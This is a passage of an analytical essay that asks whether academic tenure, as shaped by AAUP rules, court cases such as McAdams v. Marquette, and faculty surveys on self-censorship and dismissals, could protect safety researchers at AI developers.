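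A committee of seven tenured professors, elected by the whole faculty, then hears the case. Ines may bring a lawyer. The university presents its evidence first and must prove its case, which at Marquette requires "clear and convincing evidence". The AAUP also calls for a full transcript that both sides can use. If the charge is incompetence, it wants other scholars to testify, because trustees and administrators may not be able to judge the work.

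The committee reports what it thinks happened and whether that justifies dismissal. This step does the most to deter the university from dismissing someone on a pretext. Ines could admit to copying the file and argue that it was a minor breach, or that colleagues who did the same got only a warning. The committee could agree that she broke the rule and still recommend a lighter penalty. It could do so without deciding what the university's motive was, unlike a court hearing a retaliation claim.

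Marquette's committee advises the president, who makes the decision. Under the AAUP's 1940 text, both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case if possible. If Ines loses, she should still receive at least a year's salary from the date of notice, unless her conduct amounted to moral turpitude, meaning it was so blameworthy that academics generally would condemn it. She can then go to court.

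A hearing of this kind might have helped OpenAI as well as the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. One of the AAUP's stated aims in 1915 was to protect university executives and boards from unjust accusations of arbitrary conduct. If OpenAI's evidence is as strong as the company says, a finding by a panel that had seen the evidence would be more persuasive than a company statement, even if the evidence stayed confidential.

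### Which speech academic freedom covers

Academic freedom is the freedom to research, teach and speak, and tenure is one way to protect it. The AAUP holds that professors on probation, part-time staff and teaching assistants also have academic freedom, but they are easier to dismiss. A professor could also have tenure without academic freedom, if the university had to prove cause before dismissing her but could count an unwelcome article as cause. A tenure clause for safety researchers would therefore have to state which speech can never be a ground for dismissal.

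| Speech | Protection in the AAUP's 1940 text and later comments | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Full freedom to investigate and publish | The professor must perform other duties adequately; research for profit needs an understanding with the university |
| Teaching | Freedom to discuss the subject in class | No persistent intrusion of unrelated material; any religious or similar restriction must be in writing at appointment |
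| Public speech as a citizen | No censorship or discipline by the university | Dismissal only if the speech clearly demonstrates unfitness for the job |
| Criticism of one's own university | No separate mention; public criticism counts as speech by a citizen | The same as for other public speech |

Under the 1940 text, professors should also be accurate, show restraint and respect others' opinions when they speak in public. Taken literally, these duties would let a university punish almost any heated remark. The AAUP has since read them narrowly, holding that public statements "rarely bear upon" a professor's fitness. A university should also consider a professor's entire record as a teacher and scholar before dismissing them for such a statement.

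Some of these rules would do little for a safety researcher. In 1915 the AAUP left freedom of research out of its report because it considered that freedom secure. At an AI developer, it may be the least secure of the three freedoms. Nearly all research there is for profit, which the 1940 text leaves to an understanding with the employer. That text also doesn't mention internal criticism. When Ines tells the head of research that two weeks of testing is too short, she isn't publishing, teaching or speaking as a citizen. Neither text gives professors a right to disclose their employer's confidential documents, and several of the disputed dismissals at OpenAI were allegedly over such disclosures.

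### Public universities and the Constitution

The Constitution protects tenure at public universities. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a job can count as property.

David Roth taught political science at a Wisconsin state university on a contract that ran from September 1968 to June 1969. The university told him it would not rehire him and gave no reason. Roth said it was punishing him for criticising the administration. In *Board of Regents of State Colleges v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no constitutional right to a reason or a hearing. To have a property interest in a job, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", and hoping for renewal is not enough. Roth had served one year, and Wisconsin law gave teachers such a claim after four, when the university could discharge them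 only for cause and on written charges. The Court did not decide whether the university had retaliated against him.

On the same day, the Court decided the case of Robert Sindermann, who had taught in Texas's public colleges for ten years. He had spent the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the state legislature and publicly disagreed with the college's regents about whether it should become a four-year institution. The regents did not renew his contract. They issued a press release accusing him of insubordination but gave him no hearing.

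Odessa Junior College's faculty guide said that the college had no tenure system, but that the administration wanted each teacher "to feel that he has permanent tenure" as long as his work was satisfactory and his attitude cooperative. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sindermann, a teacher whose contract the college had not renewed, should have a chance to prove that such rules and understandings amounted to tenure in practice. If he succeeded, the college would have to give him a hearing, but not his job back. The Court also held that his free-speech claim did not depend on tenure, because a public college may not refuse to renew a teacher's contract in retaliation for constitutionally protected speech.

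None of this binds a private AI developer, since the Fourteenth Amendment restrains only governments. The Sindermann case still shows why a promise of job security needs precise wording, because Sindermann had to go to the Supreme Court to win the chance to prove what one vague paragraph in a handbook meant.

### How a private employer lost in court

A private university's promise of tenure is a contract, and the case of John McAdams shows what such a contract can do. McAdams had taught political science at Marquette since 1977, with tenure from 1989. In November 2014 he wrote on his personal blog about Cheryl Abbate, a graduate student who taught an ethics class. According to the post, a student told Abbate after class that gay rights should have been open to discussion, and she replied that she would not tolerate homophobic comments and invited him to drop the class. McAdams named Abbate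 and linked to her website, which gave her contact details. National media covered the story, and strangers sent her abusive and sometimes violent messages.

Marquette suspended McAdams with pay that December without giving a reason. In January 2015 it told him it intended to revoke his tenure and dismiss him. The faculty committee heard four days of evidence and wrote a 123-page report. It found that McAdams had recklessly exposed Abbate to harm, but that this was not serious enough for dismissal. It recommended suspending him without pay for one or two semesters. Marquette's president accepted the recommendation but added a condition the committee had never considered. Before returning, McAdams would have to write that his post was reckless and that he deeply regretted the harm to Abbate. He refused, so the suspension had no end date, and he sued for breach of contract.

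The trial court deferred to Marquette's own process and ruled against McAdams. In July 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed by four votes to two. McAdams had agreed to go through the internal procedure but never agreed that it would replace a lawsuit, and one clause required the university to reinstate him if a court found he was entitled to it. The majority also thought the procedure unfair. One committee member had already signed an open letter condemning McAdams, and the president, who made the actual decision, had no rules to follow.

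The contract allowed Marquette to suspend or dismiss a tenured professor only for cause, and it ruled out interpreting the kind of cause Marquette had invoked in any way that would impair academic freedom. The faculty handbook took its definition of academic freedom from the AAUP's 1940 text. Both sides agreed that McAdams wrote the post as a citizen, so Marquette could punish him only if the post clearly showed that he was unfit to be a professor. The court's majority judged the post by its content, refused to hold McAdams responsible for what strangers did after reading it, and found nothing in it that met the standard. It ordered Marquette to restore his rank, tenure, pay and benefits and to give him back pay.

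The two dissenting justices thought the majority had left out important facts. McAdams had given journalists a recording of the conversation and promoted the story on radio and television. Abbate had feared for her safety and moved to another university. The dissenting justices also argued that a private Jesuit university has its own academic freedom, including the right to decide who may teach there, and that tenured professors understood the issue better than judges did. Marquette University (2018) promised to comply but insisted that the case had always been about McAdams's conduct towards a student teacher. The AAUP, which had filed a brief in the case, praised the ruling in *McAdams v. Marquette University* as one of the best on academic freedom in decades.

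The dissent has a point about Abbate. If a post is judged only by its words, it is hard to deal with someone who uses a large audience against a junior colleague, and an AI developer would probably want its contract to cover that case. But the university chose the contract's wording, and the majority's reading seems more natural.

According to Urban Milwaukee's *Marquette emphasizes employer rights in oral arguments to Wisconsin Supreme Court*, Marquette University defended its right as a private employer to maintain standards of behaviour. It lost because it had given up part of that right by contract. The court's reasoning depended little on Marquette being a university. The majority quoted an earlier federal decision in which the court saw no reason for judges to defer more to universities than to other businesses. An AI developer that signed similar clauses could lose for the same reason.

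The company might also avoid losing. Courts in other states may be more deferential, as an Ohio appeals court was when John Carroll University dismissed a professor. The company could also require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute. The Wisconsin court noted that judges will generally uphold an arbitrator's award even if it is wrong about the facts or the law. Winning can also take years. McAdams won about three and a half years after Marquette first suspended him, and he went without pay for more than two of those years. A safety researcher who won on that timetable would return long after the company had released the model in question.

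### Why an employer might want to offer tenure

In 1988 the economist Lorne Carmichael proposed a reason, unrelated to free speech, why tenure might benefit the employer as well as the professor. University administrators cannot tell which young mathematician is the most promising, so they rely on the mathematicians they already employ. If the university could fire its weakest mathematicians to make room for better ones, those doing the hiring would have a reason to recommend people worse than themselves. Tenure removes that threat, so they can give honest recommendations without risking their jobs. A football club doesn't have this problem, because its managers can judge players without asking the current team.

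This explanation applies only weakly to AI developers. Researchers there assess job candidates, but many of their managers are also researchers and can check the assessment. A growing company can also hire a brilliant newcomer without dismissing anyone. The argument best fits a small specialist team with a fixed number of posts and no managers who understand its work. Even then, it applies as much to researchers who make models more capable as to those who make them safer.

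In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) start from the fact that scientists like to choose their own problems. A university lets them choose, so it can pay them less than a company that tells them what to work on. In return for the higher pay, the company gets more of their effort on the project it cares about.

A simplified version of the model has five quantities. *V* is the value of completing a project's current stage, and *p* is the probability that a scientist working on it succeeds. *R* is the salary a scientist would accept if given complete freedom. With probability *a*, the scientist will turn out to prefer other work that does not advance the project. Having to work on the project anyway would then be as unpleasant as losing an amount of money *z*.

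At the university, the scientist works on the project only with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected gain after salary is (1 − *a*)*pV* − *R*. At the company, the scientist always works on the project but demands an extra *az* in salary for the risk of having to do unwelcome work, so the expected gain is *pV* − *R* − *az*. The company's advantage is the difference, *a*(*pV* − *z*), so it pays to direct scientists only when the project's expected value, *pV*, exceeds *z*, the amount they would pay to be left alone.

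Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.4, *R* is $100,000 and *z* is $250,000. The university pays $100,000 and the company $200,000.

| Stage of the project | Value of success (*V*) | Expected gain with freedom | Expected gain with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $400,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Late | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Success at an early stage is worth less because the later stages may still fail. It is therefore better to give researchers freedom early on and to direct their work near the end. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applied the model to research on mice and predicted that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

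A company could try to pay the low salary by promising freedom and then breaking the promise. Once the scientist wanted to work on something else, ordering her back to a late-stage project would raise the company's expected gain by $500,000. A scientist who expected this would not believe the promise and would ask for $200,000 from the start. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe academia as a "precommitment mechanism", a way for the employer to bind itself in advance.

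This part of the model applies well to AI developers. Some researchers value freedom, as Miles Brundage's resignation from OpenAI showed. A developer that could make a binding promise of freedom might recruit such people for less money, or recruit some who would otherwise refuse. The promise would make most sense for early-stage work, such as basic research on how to detect deception in models. It would make least sense for testing a finished model in the weeks before release, because the company needs those tests run whether or not researchers find them interesting. But a researcher's objection is most likely to cost the company money during those weeks.

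The model is also a poor guide to safety research because Aghion and colleagues deliberately built it without relying on benefits to outsiders. Suppose a researcher could find a flaw that would delay a release, costing the company $1 million but sparing the public $10 million in damage. Unless the company expected to pay for that damage, it would gain by assigning her to something else, and any saving on her salary would probably be too small to change that. The company would therefore have little reason of its own to promise her the freedom to look for the flaw, even though the public would have good reason to want her to have it.

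## Does tenure make academics speak more freely?

Marquette's contract protected John McAdams after he published his blog post. Defenders of tenure also expect it to make professors willing to speak in the first place. An AI developer that copied tenure would need it to do the same for safety researchers, because the right to a hearing doesn't help a researcher who keeps quiet about a danger.

Tenured academics report speaking somewhat more freely than untenured ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from tenure. The main studies also measured things slightly different from dissent: what professors said their colleagues would do, how often they said they held back, and how many papers they published before and after tenure. None observed what professors did when they found something their own university would not welcome.

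### What professors expect of one another

In *Is tenure justified?* (2007), Stephen Ceci, Wendy Williams and Katrin Mueller-Johnson tested whether tenure makes academics speak more freely. They surveyed 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked US institutions and gave them dilemmas about teaching, research and wrongdoing, such as whether to teach a course that colleagues disliked or whether to report a professor for misusing grant money. Respondents said how colleagues would typically react and how they would react themselves.

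Respondents expected full professors to be the most likely to teach an unpopular course, research a controversial topic and report wrongdoing. They thought associate professors, who hold the rank at which US academics usually receive tenure, were less likely to do so. Respondents expected the largest increase in this willingness to come with promotion to full professor, but if job security frees people to speak, it should come earlier, with tenure.

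Ceci and Williams explained the result in a *Chronicle of Higher Education* essay, which Soltan (2007) quotes in the blog post *Even With Tenure, Profs Pissing Their Pants*. They argued that tenured associate professors keep quiet until they become full professors, usually 12 to 20 years after the PhD, to avoid spoiling their chances of promotion.

The study's main weakness is that it measured beliefs rather than behavior. The essay describes how associate professors "behaved", but the survey recorded what respondents thought associate professors would do, and respondents may have been repeating a stereotype about timid associates and fearless old professors. Some of their beliefs must have been wrong, because respondents on the whole thought others were more likely to exercise academic freedom than they were themselves, which cannot be true of everyone. This does not invalidate the comparison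 between ranks, since someone who overestimates everybody's courage can still put the ranks in the right order, but it makes the size of the differences hard to trust.

In a commentary published alongside the study, Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner (2007) argued that job security is an important influence, but that professors also weigh other career goals and their chances of moving elsewhere. They thought this might explain the differences between ranks. Their point applies with some force to safety researchers, who have only a few leading developers to choose from. Tenure at one developer would not oblige the others to hire a researcher with a reputation for making trouble.

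Soltan's less flattering explanation is that most professors are "born scared" and choose the job because it is secure. She offered no data, but she could be right. A developer that offered tenure might attract more cautious applicants than it does now, and they might stay cautious after getting it.

In *Tenure and academic freedom*, their reply to the commentaries, Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2007) maintained that tenure has many important benefits but that fostering academic freedom is not one of them. This claim goes further than their data allow, because a survey of beliefs about typical colleagues cannot show that tenure has no effect on speech. The essay itself acknowledged that tenure may protect the few professors brave enough to teach or publish highly controversial material.

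The essay also mentioned Britain, which ended tenure for academics appointed or promoted after November 1987. The same law lets them express unpopular views without putting their jobs at risk. A study of whether British academics spoke less freely after 1987 would be a better test of tenure than American professors' opinions of one another.

### How often professors hold back

Other surveys ask professors whether they censor themselves, so respondents don't have to guess about their colleagues. The best known come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group that campaigns for free speech. In its 2022 survey of nearly 1,500 faculty, 42% of untenured respondents and 31% of tenured ones reported censoring themselves, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

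FIRE ran a much larger survey between March and May 2024, reported in *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024). FIRE emailed 112,510 faculty members at 55 universities, mostly elite private institutions and large state ones, and received 6,269 responses. The survey defined self-censorship as refraining from sharing views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. In every professional setting the survey covered, a larger share of untenured than tenured faculty said they were likely to censor themselves.

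One question asked how often respondents hid their political beliefs from other faculty to try to keep their jobs. The James G. Martin Center's *Let's Hear It From the Faculty* (2025) gives the result for untenured respondents, and Honeycutt gives the overall result. The figure below for tenured respondents is a rough estimate from those two numbers, based on the assumption that everyone ranked associate professor or above had tenure and nobody else did.

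| Group in FIRE's 2024 survey | Hid political beliefs at least occasionally to keep their job |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 28% |
| Untenured | 34% |
| Tenured (estimate) | about 25% |
| Liberal | 17% |
| Moderate | 35% |
| Conservative | 55% |

The gap between untenured and tenured faculty is about 9 percentage points here and was 11 in 2022. The gap between conservatives and liberals is 38 points. Most respondents were left of centre, so liberals had less reason to hide their views. So whether a professor's views are welcome seems to matter far more than tenure. A survey of all staff at an AI developer might likewise find little fear of speaking simply because most employees agree with the company's plans, and the answers of those who disagree would be more informative.

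How freely professors share political opinions is also a poor measure of how freely they criticize their employer. The closest question in the survey was about conversations with administrators. About 27% of respondents said they censored themselves in these conversations at least a couple of times a week, almost the same share as for conversations with other faculty. Most professors presumably talk to colleagues more often than to administrators, so they may be more guarded with administrators than these figures suggest.

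Fear of colleagues still matters because tenure does little to restrain them. About 22% of respondents said that other faculty had pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 15% said the administration had. More respondents worried about damage to their reputation (40%) than about losing their job (23%) if someone misunderstood them. A tenured professor can still lose friends, co-authors and invitations, and a safety researcher with tenure could too, especially if their objection delayed a release that colleagues had spent a year on.

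These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the people FIRE contacted in 2024 replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. But the most frightened may not have replied at all. One professor told FIRE that it had taken two weeks to find the courage to answer. If fear kept more untenured than tenured faculty from replying, the survey understates the gap between them.

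Results also vary between surveys. Inside Higher Ed reports that 36% of respondents to FIRE's 2022 survey said they were at least "likely" to censor themselves in academic publications, compared with 27% in 2024. Professors may have become bolder, but FIRE also recruited the two samples differently. The nine-point drop is about as large as the gap between tenured and untenured faculty.

Newer surveys mostly look at other causes of silence. AcademicJobs' *Recent Survey Uncovers Widespread Self-Censorship Among Faculty* describes a poll of 4,003 researchers that the consultancy Ithaka S+R released in April 2026. In the 21 states that restrict the teaching of "divisive concepts", 29% of researchers said they had deliberately limited the topics they worked on because of the restrictions. In an earlier survey covered by Higher Ed Dive, about 29% of faculty in states with such laws felt unable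 to teach their courses as they wanted, compared with 23% in other states.

Surveys at single universities give similar results but are harder to generalise from. The University of Michigan Faculty Senate (2026) wrote that at least half of respondents to its February 2025 survey were censoring their teaching. About a third of respondents to a Yale survey said they avoided potentially controversial topics, but Inside Investigator quotes one of the people behind it as "not making a claim about proportions". *Faculty Perspectives and Experiences Related to Academic Freedom* (2024), a national survey by AAC&U, found that 39% of respondents said colleagues in their department had become less willing to express controversial views in class. That question also relies on people's judgments of their colleagues, which were inaccurate in Ceci and colleagues' survey.

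### Rank, age and selection

A survey could find tenured professors more outspoken than untenured ones even if tenure itself had no effect, because the two groups differ in more than job security. Tenured professors are older, and people often become less anxious about their careers as they age. Many are close enough to retirement to care less about their next job. They also have savings, a reputation and often a higher rank. In Ithaka S+R's 2024 survey on academic freedom, 77% of respondents were 45 or older, and 49% had tenure.

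The untenured group is also mixed. It includes assistant professors who hope to get tenure within a few years and lecturers on short contracts who will never be considered for it. Fear might silence both, but assistant professors risk losing their chance at tenure as well as their jobs. One Cornell professor told FIRE that after they spoke up at a faculty meeting, a senior colleague bluntly warned them to keep quiet for the sake of their tenure vote.

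If probation makes assistant professors quieter than they would be in an ordinary job, part of the gap in the surveys comes from people holding back until they have tenure, and the benefit of tenure is smaller than the gap suggests. An AI developer that offered tenure could have the same problem. If Ines's colleagues were to vote on her tenure next year, she might object less often than she does now as an at-will employee.

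Selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Departments may grant tenure to confident people who would have spoken up anyway, which makes tenure look more effective than it is. They may also deny it to outspoken people who annoy them, which makes it look less effective. Suppose a university has 100 assistant professors, 40 of them outspoken and 60 quiet. It denies tenure to half of the outspoken ones and a quarter of the quiet ones, which leaves 20 outspoken and 45 quiet. Tenure then leads 9 of the quiet ones to speak up. A survey would show that 40% of assistant professors and 45% of tenured professors were outspoken, a small difference even though tenure had changed the behaviour of a fifth of the quiet professors who received it.

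Comparing the same people before and after tenure would avoid much of this. Nobody seems to have done that for dissent on a large scale, but good before-and-after evidence exists about research.

### Research before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) compared the publications of 12,611 US academics in the five years before and the five years after they received tenure. The academics came from 15 disciplines and received tenure between 2012 and 2015.

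Output rose steeply during probation and usually peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep had already found falling publication counts among economics and finance professors in 2018. The larger study by Tripodi and colleagues also found a decline in economics, but showed that economists are not typical of academics in general. Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing altogether.

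This partly answers the objection, which an AI developer might raise, that researchers with secure jobs would stop working. Research at a developer is probably more like research in a laboratory subject than in economics, because it depends on teams and expensive equipment. But professors who run laboratories must keep winning outside grants, so they are still under pressure to produce after they get tenure. A developer could keep up similar pressure through its control of computing time.

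Tripodi and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, though nearly everyone also continued with an old one. The researchers counted a paper as novel if it drew on an unusual combination of earlier work, and as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. After tenure, the share of novel papers rose and the share of hits fell. That is roughly what one would expect if tenure encouraged people to take risks, since risky projects fail more often.

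The change in output has a fairly clear link to tenure. It came at the same point relative to tenure whether people received it 6 or 14 years after their PhD. Researchers from similar PhD programmes who moved to Europe or joined government laboratories showed no such change. Novelty rose more gradually, with no obvious jump at tenure, so the increase may owe as much to experience, bigger teams or better funding as to job security. Tripodi and colleagues say their results are correlational. They also left out people who were denied tenure, so the study cannot show how those people's research would have developed with a secure job.

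Even if tenure did cause the increase in novelty, that would tell us little about whether it makes academics more willing to criticise their employer. A chemist who tries an unusual combination of methods risks wasting several years, but administrators have no reason to be angry, because the university loses little if the idea fails and gains prestige if it works. Satrajit Chatterjee took the opposite kind of risk when he wrote a rebuttal of a Google paper. Checking a published result is fairly conventional science, but his conclusion embarrassed the company that employed him.

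In FIRE's 2024 survey, 20% of respondents said they were likely to censor themselves in choosing research topics, compared with 42% in the classroom and 56% in email or online. Professors feel freer in choosing topics than in these other settings, so evidence that they choose topics freely does not show that they would speak up where they feel less free.

The research findings therefore fit the economic argument for giving scientists freedom in early-stage work better than they fit the argument for protecting dissent. A developer could not infer from them that researchers with secure jobs would tell the chief executive to postpone a release.

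### How much of the difference is job security?

In the surveys, the gap between tenured and untenured academics is roughly ten percentage points. If the biases from age, rank and selection cancelled out, tenure would make about one academic in ten more willing to speak, but they may well not. The true effect could be close to zero or twice the size of the gap, and the available studies cannot show precisely how much of the gap comes from job security and how much from selection.

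Tenure may not have a larger effect because tenured associate professors still want a promotion, while full professors have little left to ask for. This is simpler than the popular explanation, which is that people who spend six or seven years pleasing senior colleagues keep the habit. The results of Ceci and colleagues count somewhat against the habit explanation, since respondents expected full professors to be the boldest even though they have had the longest time to become cautious. Both this objection and the promotion explanation rest on beliefs about colleagues, but the promotion explanation fits what Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner wrote about career goals.

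If it is right, a safety researcher whose only protection was tenure would be in much the same position as an associate professor. The company could not easily dismiss her, but it would still decide her promotion, bonus and share of computing time, so she would have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the people who made those decisions. Tenure would probably do more to encourage her to speak if the company also took some of those decisions away from the managers she might have to criticise.

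A small average effect could still be worth having, because it may take only one person to report a danger. If 20 researchers know about a falsified safety test and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Raising each person's chance to 10% raises the chance of at least one report to 88%. If only two people know, the same change raises it from about 10% to 19%, so the test would still probably go unreported. Colleagues who share a manager are unlikely to decide independently, so the real benefit for a large team would be smaller than calculated here.

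## How tenure has failed to protect academics

Some tenured professors may keep quiet because they know that tenure can fail to protect them. Universities have dismissed tenured professors over their opinions, turned away outspoken candidates before they got tenure, and closed departments that had tenured staff. State legislatures have rewritten tenure rules, and administrators can punish professors without dismissing them. An AI developer could do something similar to each of these, so anyone who copies tenure into a company contract should plan for them all.

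### Dismissal despite tenure

Maura Finkelstein was a tenured associate professor who chaired the department of sociology and anthropology at Muhlenberg College, a private college in Pennsylvania. She reposted a Palestinian American artist's statement that criticised Zionists and told readers not to "welcome them in your spaces". After a student complained, the college opened an equal opportunity investigation, suspended Finkelstein in January 2024 and dismissed her that May. The college was also under outside pressure from a federal civil rights investigation, which complaints from Jewish students and faculty had prompted, according to The Times of Israel's *US college in spotlight after Jewish prof. claims she was fired*.

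Tenure is supposed to guarantee a hearing before dismissal. Muhlenberg did not let Finkelstein appeal to a faculty panel until months after dismissing her, according to the AAUP's *Muhlenberg Censured; Albertus Magnus Removed from Censure*. The panel unanimously recommended that the college reconsider. The AAUP's *Academic Freedom and Tenure* recounts that the president replied in March 2025 that her conduct "could be viewed as flagrant disregard" of college rules, but that she had resigned and there was nothing left to decide. The AAUP then added Muhlenberg to its list of censured administrations, which embarrasses a college but does not reinstate anyone.

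In September 2025 Texas State University also dismissed a tenured professor without a hearing. Tom Alter, a historian, had spoken about anarchist organising at an online socialist conference in his own time. Whitford (2026), in *Texas's Blue Wave Could Help Ousted Professors Win Cases*, reports that the university's president, under pressure from state politicians, announced on Facebook that Alter had lost his job for "inciting violence". Alter learned of it when someone texted him a link to the announcement, according to *Tenure Under Threat* (2026). On the same day a gunman killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, and universities in several states soon began punishing staff for posts about the killing.

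| Tenured professor | What preceded the dismissal | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maura Finkelstein, Muhlenberg | Repost criticising Zionists | Resigned; AAUP censured the college |
| Tom Alter, Texas State | Talk at a socialist conference | Still suing for reinstatement in November 2026 |
| Darren Michael, Austin Peay State | Repost of a news headline about Kirk | Reinstated in December 2025, with a $500,000 settlement |
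| Michael Hook, South Dakota | Post about Kirk | University abandoned the dismissal in October 2025 during a legal battle |
| Sang Hea Kil, San José State | Pro-Palestinian protests | Arbitrator ordered reinstatement in June 2026 |
| Matthew Abraham, Arizona | Criticism of the university's diversity policies | Judge upheld the dismissal in November 2026 |

Kil's case shows how much depends on who makes the final decision. San José State charged her with unprofessional conduct during a disrupted lecture, a sit-in and a two-week encampment. A faculty committee found that she had broken the university's protest rules on two of the three occasions, but it thought the university had made only a "meager case" for dismissal and declined to impose any penalty. The president dismissed her anyway. Her union's contract allowed an appeal to binding arbitration, and the arbitrator ordered the university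 to take her back. In *A Big Win for Academic Freedom*, Reichman (2026) welcomed the ruling as a major victory.

Arizona also overruled a faculty committee when it dismissed Abraham. He had to go to court, where a judge rejected his claims that the university had retaliated against him and denied him due process (The College Fix's *Judge upholds firing of U. Arizona professor who criticized school's DEI policies* (2026)). *Judge rules against ex-U of A professor who alleged wrongful firing* (Sannappanavar, 2026) also reports that the judge found the dismissal justified. The two cases may have ended differently because their facts differed, but a committee that only advises management is still a weak safeguard. Kil won because her contract gave the final decision to someone the president could not overrule.

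Even professors who win spend months out of work, about seven in Kil's case. In November 2026, a fired Arkansas professor was still in litigation over comments about Kirk, and Emory University, a private employer, was asking a court to throw out a similar suit (The College Fix's *Fired U. Arkansas professor continues legal battle over online comments* (2026)). Alter's prospects may depend on an election. He told Whitford that he was optimistic because in January Democrats would take over the Texas attorney general's office, which represents his university.

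Deepa Das Acevedo, a legal anthropologist at Emory who studies tenure, said in *Tenure Under Threat* that universities have become more willing to break the rules and pay a settlement if they lose. A leading AI developer could treat a for-cause contract the same way, since $500,000 is a trivial sum for such a company.

### How often speech costs tenured professors their jobs

FIRE, the group behind the surveys of self-censorship, also keeps the best-known database of attempts to punish academics for speech that the First Amendment protects, or would protect at a public university. It recorded 1,080 attempts between 2000 and 2022. They led to 225 dismissals, 60 of them of tenured professors. Fifty of those 60 came after 2010.

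About 10% of the attempts against tenured scholars ended in dismissal, compared with 37% of those against untenured scholars. The 10% may be slightly too low, because FIRE seems to count some professors still on probation as tenured. Howell (2021), in *Academic Inequities*, found a similar gap in the same database for 2015 to 2021, when 13% of tenured and 39% of untenured targets lost their jobs.

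Tenured professors in general face a very small risk of dismissal. The United States has about 300,000 of them, so 60 dismissals in 23 years is one professor in 115,000 each year. But most of them never say anything that leads to a call for punishment. For those who do, the 10% figure is more relevant.

FIRE's numbers depend on what becomes public. FIRE (2026) acknowledges that its database is not exhaustive, and Howell notes that most of the information comes from the press. A university can decline to renew a lecturer's contract without anyone noticing, which would make untenured staff look safer than they are. But a lecturer who receives only a warning is also unlikely to make the news, and missing those cases would make untenured staff look less safe than they are. It is hard to say which error is larger.

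For safety researchers, the most worrying figure is the dismissal rate for speech about the university itself. Of the 259 attempts in FIRE's "institutional policy" category, which covers views on matters such as conflicts of interest, funding and scandals, 94 (36%) ended in dismissal. The rate was 15% for speech about race and 14% for speech about party politics. FIRE does not separate tenured from untenured scholars here, so some of the difference could be because those who criticised their universities had less job security. Even so, criticising an employer seems considerably more dangerous than criticising almost anything else, and it is the kind of speech safety researchers most need to be able to use.

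The number of cases has since risen. *Universities treated free speech as expendable in 2025*, an opinion column in The Blaze, reports that FIRE counted a record 525 attempts to punish scholars that year and 29 dismissals, 18 of them over comments about Kirk. The column does not give the number of dismissed scholars who had tenure.

### Protection that has not yet begun

In 2014 the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign withdrew its offer of a tenured post in American Indian studies to Steven Salaita, after he posted tweets criticising Israel's actions in Gaza and major donors put pressure on the university. Salaita had already resigned from a tenured post elsewhere. The university argued that he was not yet an employee because its trustees had never approved the appointment. It settled his lawsuit in 2015 for $875,000, including legal fees, but did not hire him.

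Trustees can also withhold tenure from someone the university has agreed to hire. Axios' *Hard Truths* (2021) describes how the University of North Carolina's trustees blocked tenure for Nikole Hannah-Jones, the journalist who created the *New York Times*'s "1619 Project" on slavery in American history. They later approved it, but by then she had lost interest, and she took a job at Howard University.

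Denying tenure is far easier than revoking it, because the university does not have to prove that the candidate did anything wrong. DePaul University denied tenure to the political scientist Norman Finkelstein although his department and college had both voted in favour. The law professor Alan Dershowitz had campaigned against him. An untenured professor may also lose their job before any tenure vote. The University of Mississippi did not renew the contract of Garrett Felber, an assistant professor, in 2020. According to *Skirmishes* (Das Acevedo, 2025), the university found Felber difficult to work with, whereas Felber thought donors disliked his research on abolishing prisons. Both explanations could be true, but there was no hearing at which someone had to decide.

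If universities regularly filter out troublemakers before tenure, FIRE's figures make tenure look more effective than it is, because some of the people most likely to need it never receive it. Nobody can count these people from public records, since universities usually keep tenure decisions confidential.

Most US academics will never face a tenure decision. Colby's *Data Snapshot* reports that about 23% of faculty outside medicine had full-time tenured posts in autumn 2023, down from 39% in 1987. Another 9% or so were on probation for tenure, and 68% held jobs that could not lead to it. Universities could lower the tenured share without dismissing anyone by adding other jobs faster. Between 2002 and 2023, tenured posts grew by about 6%, while full-time posts without a path to tenure grew by 65%.

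A developer that strongly protected its permanent safety staff could likewise withdraw offers from outspoken candidates or move sensitive work to contractors and visiting fellows.

### Removing the post instead of the person

Most tenured professors who lose their jobs are laid off rather than dismissed for cause, according to *Riffed* (Das Acevedo, 2025). *Tenure Under Threat* reports her finding that layoffs at just 13 universities ended more tenured professors' jobs in five years than dismissals for cause did at all US universities in 20 years.

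The AAUP now defines financial exigency as a crisis that threatens the whole institution and that milder measures cannot relieve. Many universities now lay off tenured staff without waiting for such a crisis. William Paterson University in New Jersey laid off 13 tenured or tenure-track professors in 2021 without formally declaring exigency. In the same year, the Kansas Board of Regents voted to let its universities terminate tenured professors without such a declaration. Wisconsin's regents gained the power to lay off tenured professors when closing a programme, and in 2024 they used it to lay off 35 at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee.

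Universities usually have some choice about who loses their job when they make cuts. The AAUP's *Role of the Faculty in Conditions of Financial Exigency* (2025) describes cuts at two campuses in Nevada. In 2010 the Reno campus closed 23 degree programmes and laid off nearly twenty tenured professors. Soon afterwards the Las Vegas campus eliminated 18 programmes and more than three hundred positions, but laid off no tenured professors. Las Vegas may have had more vacant posts to cut. Still, a university can close a programme without dismissing its tenured staff by moving them to another department.

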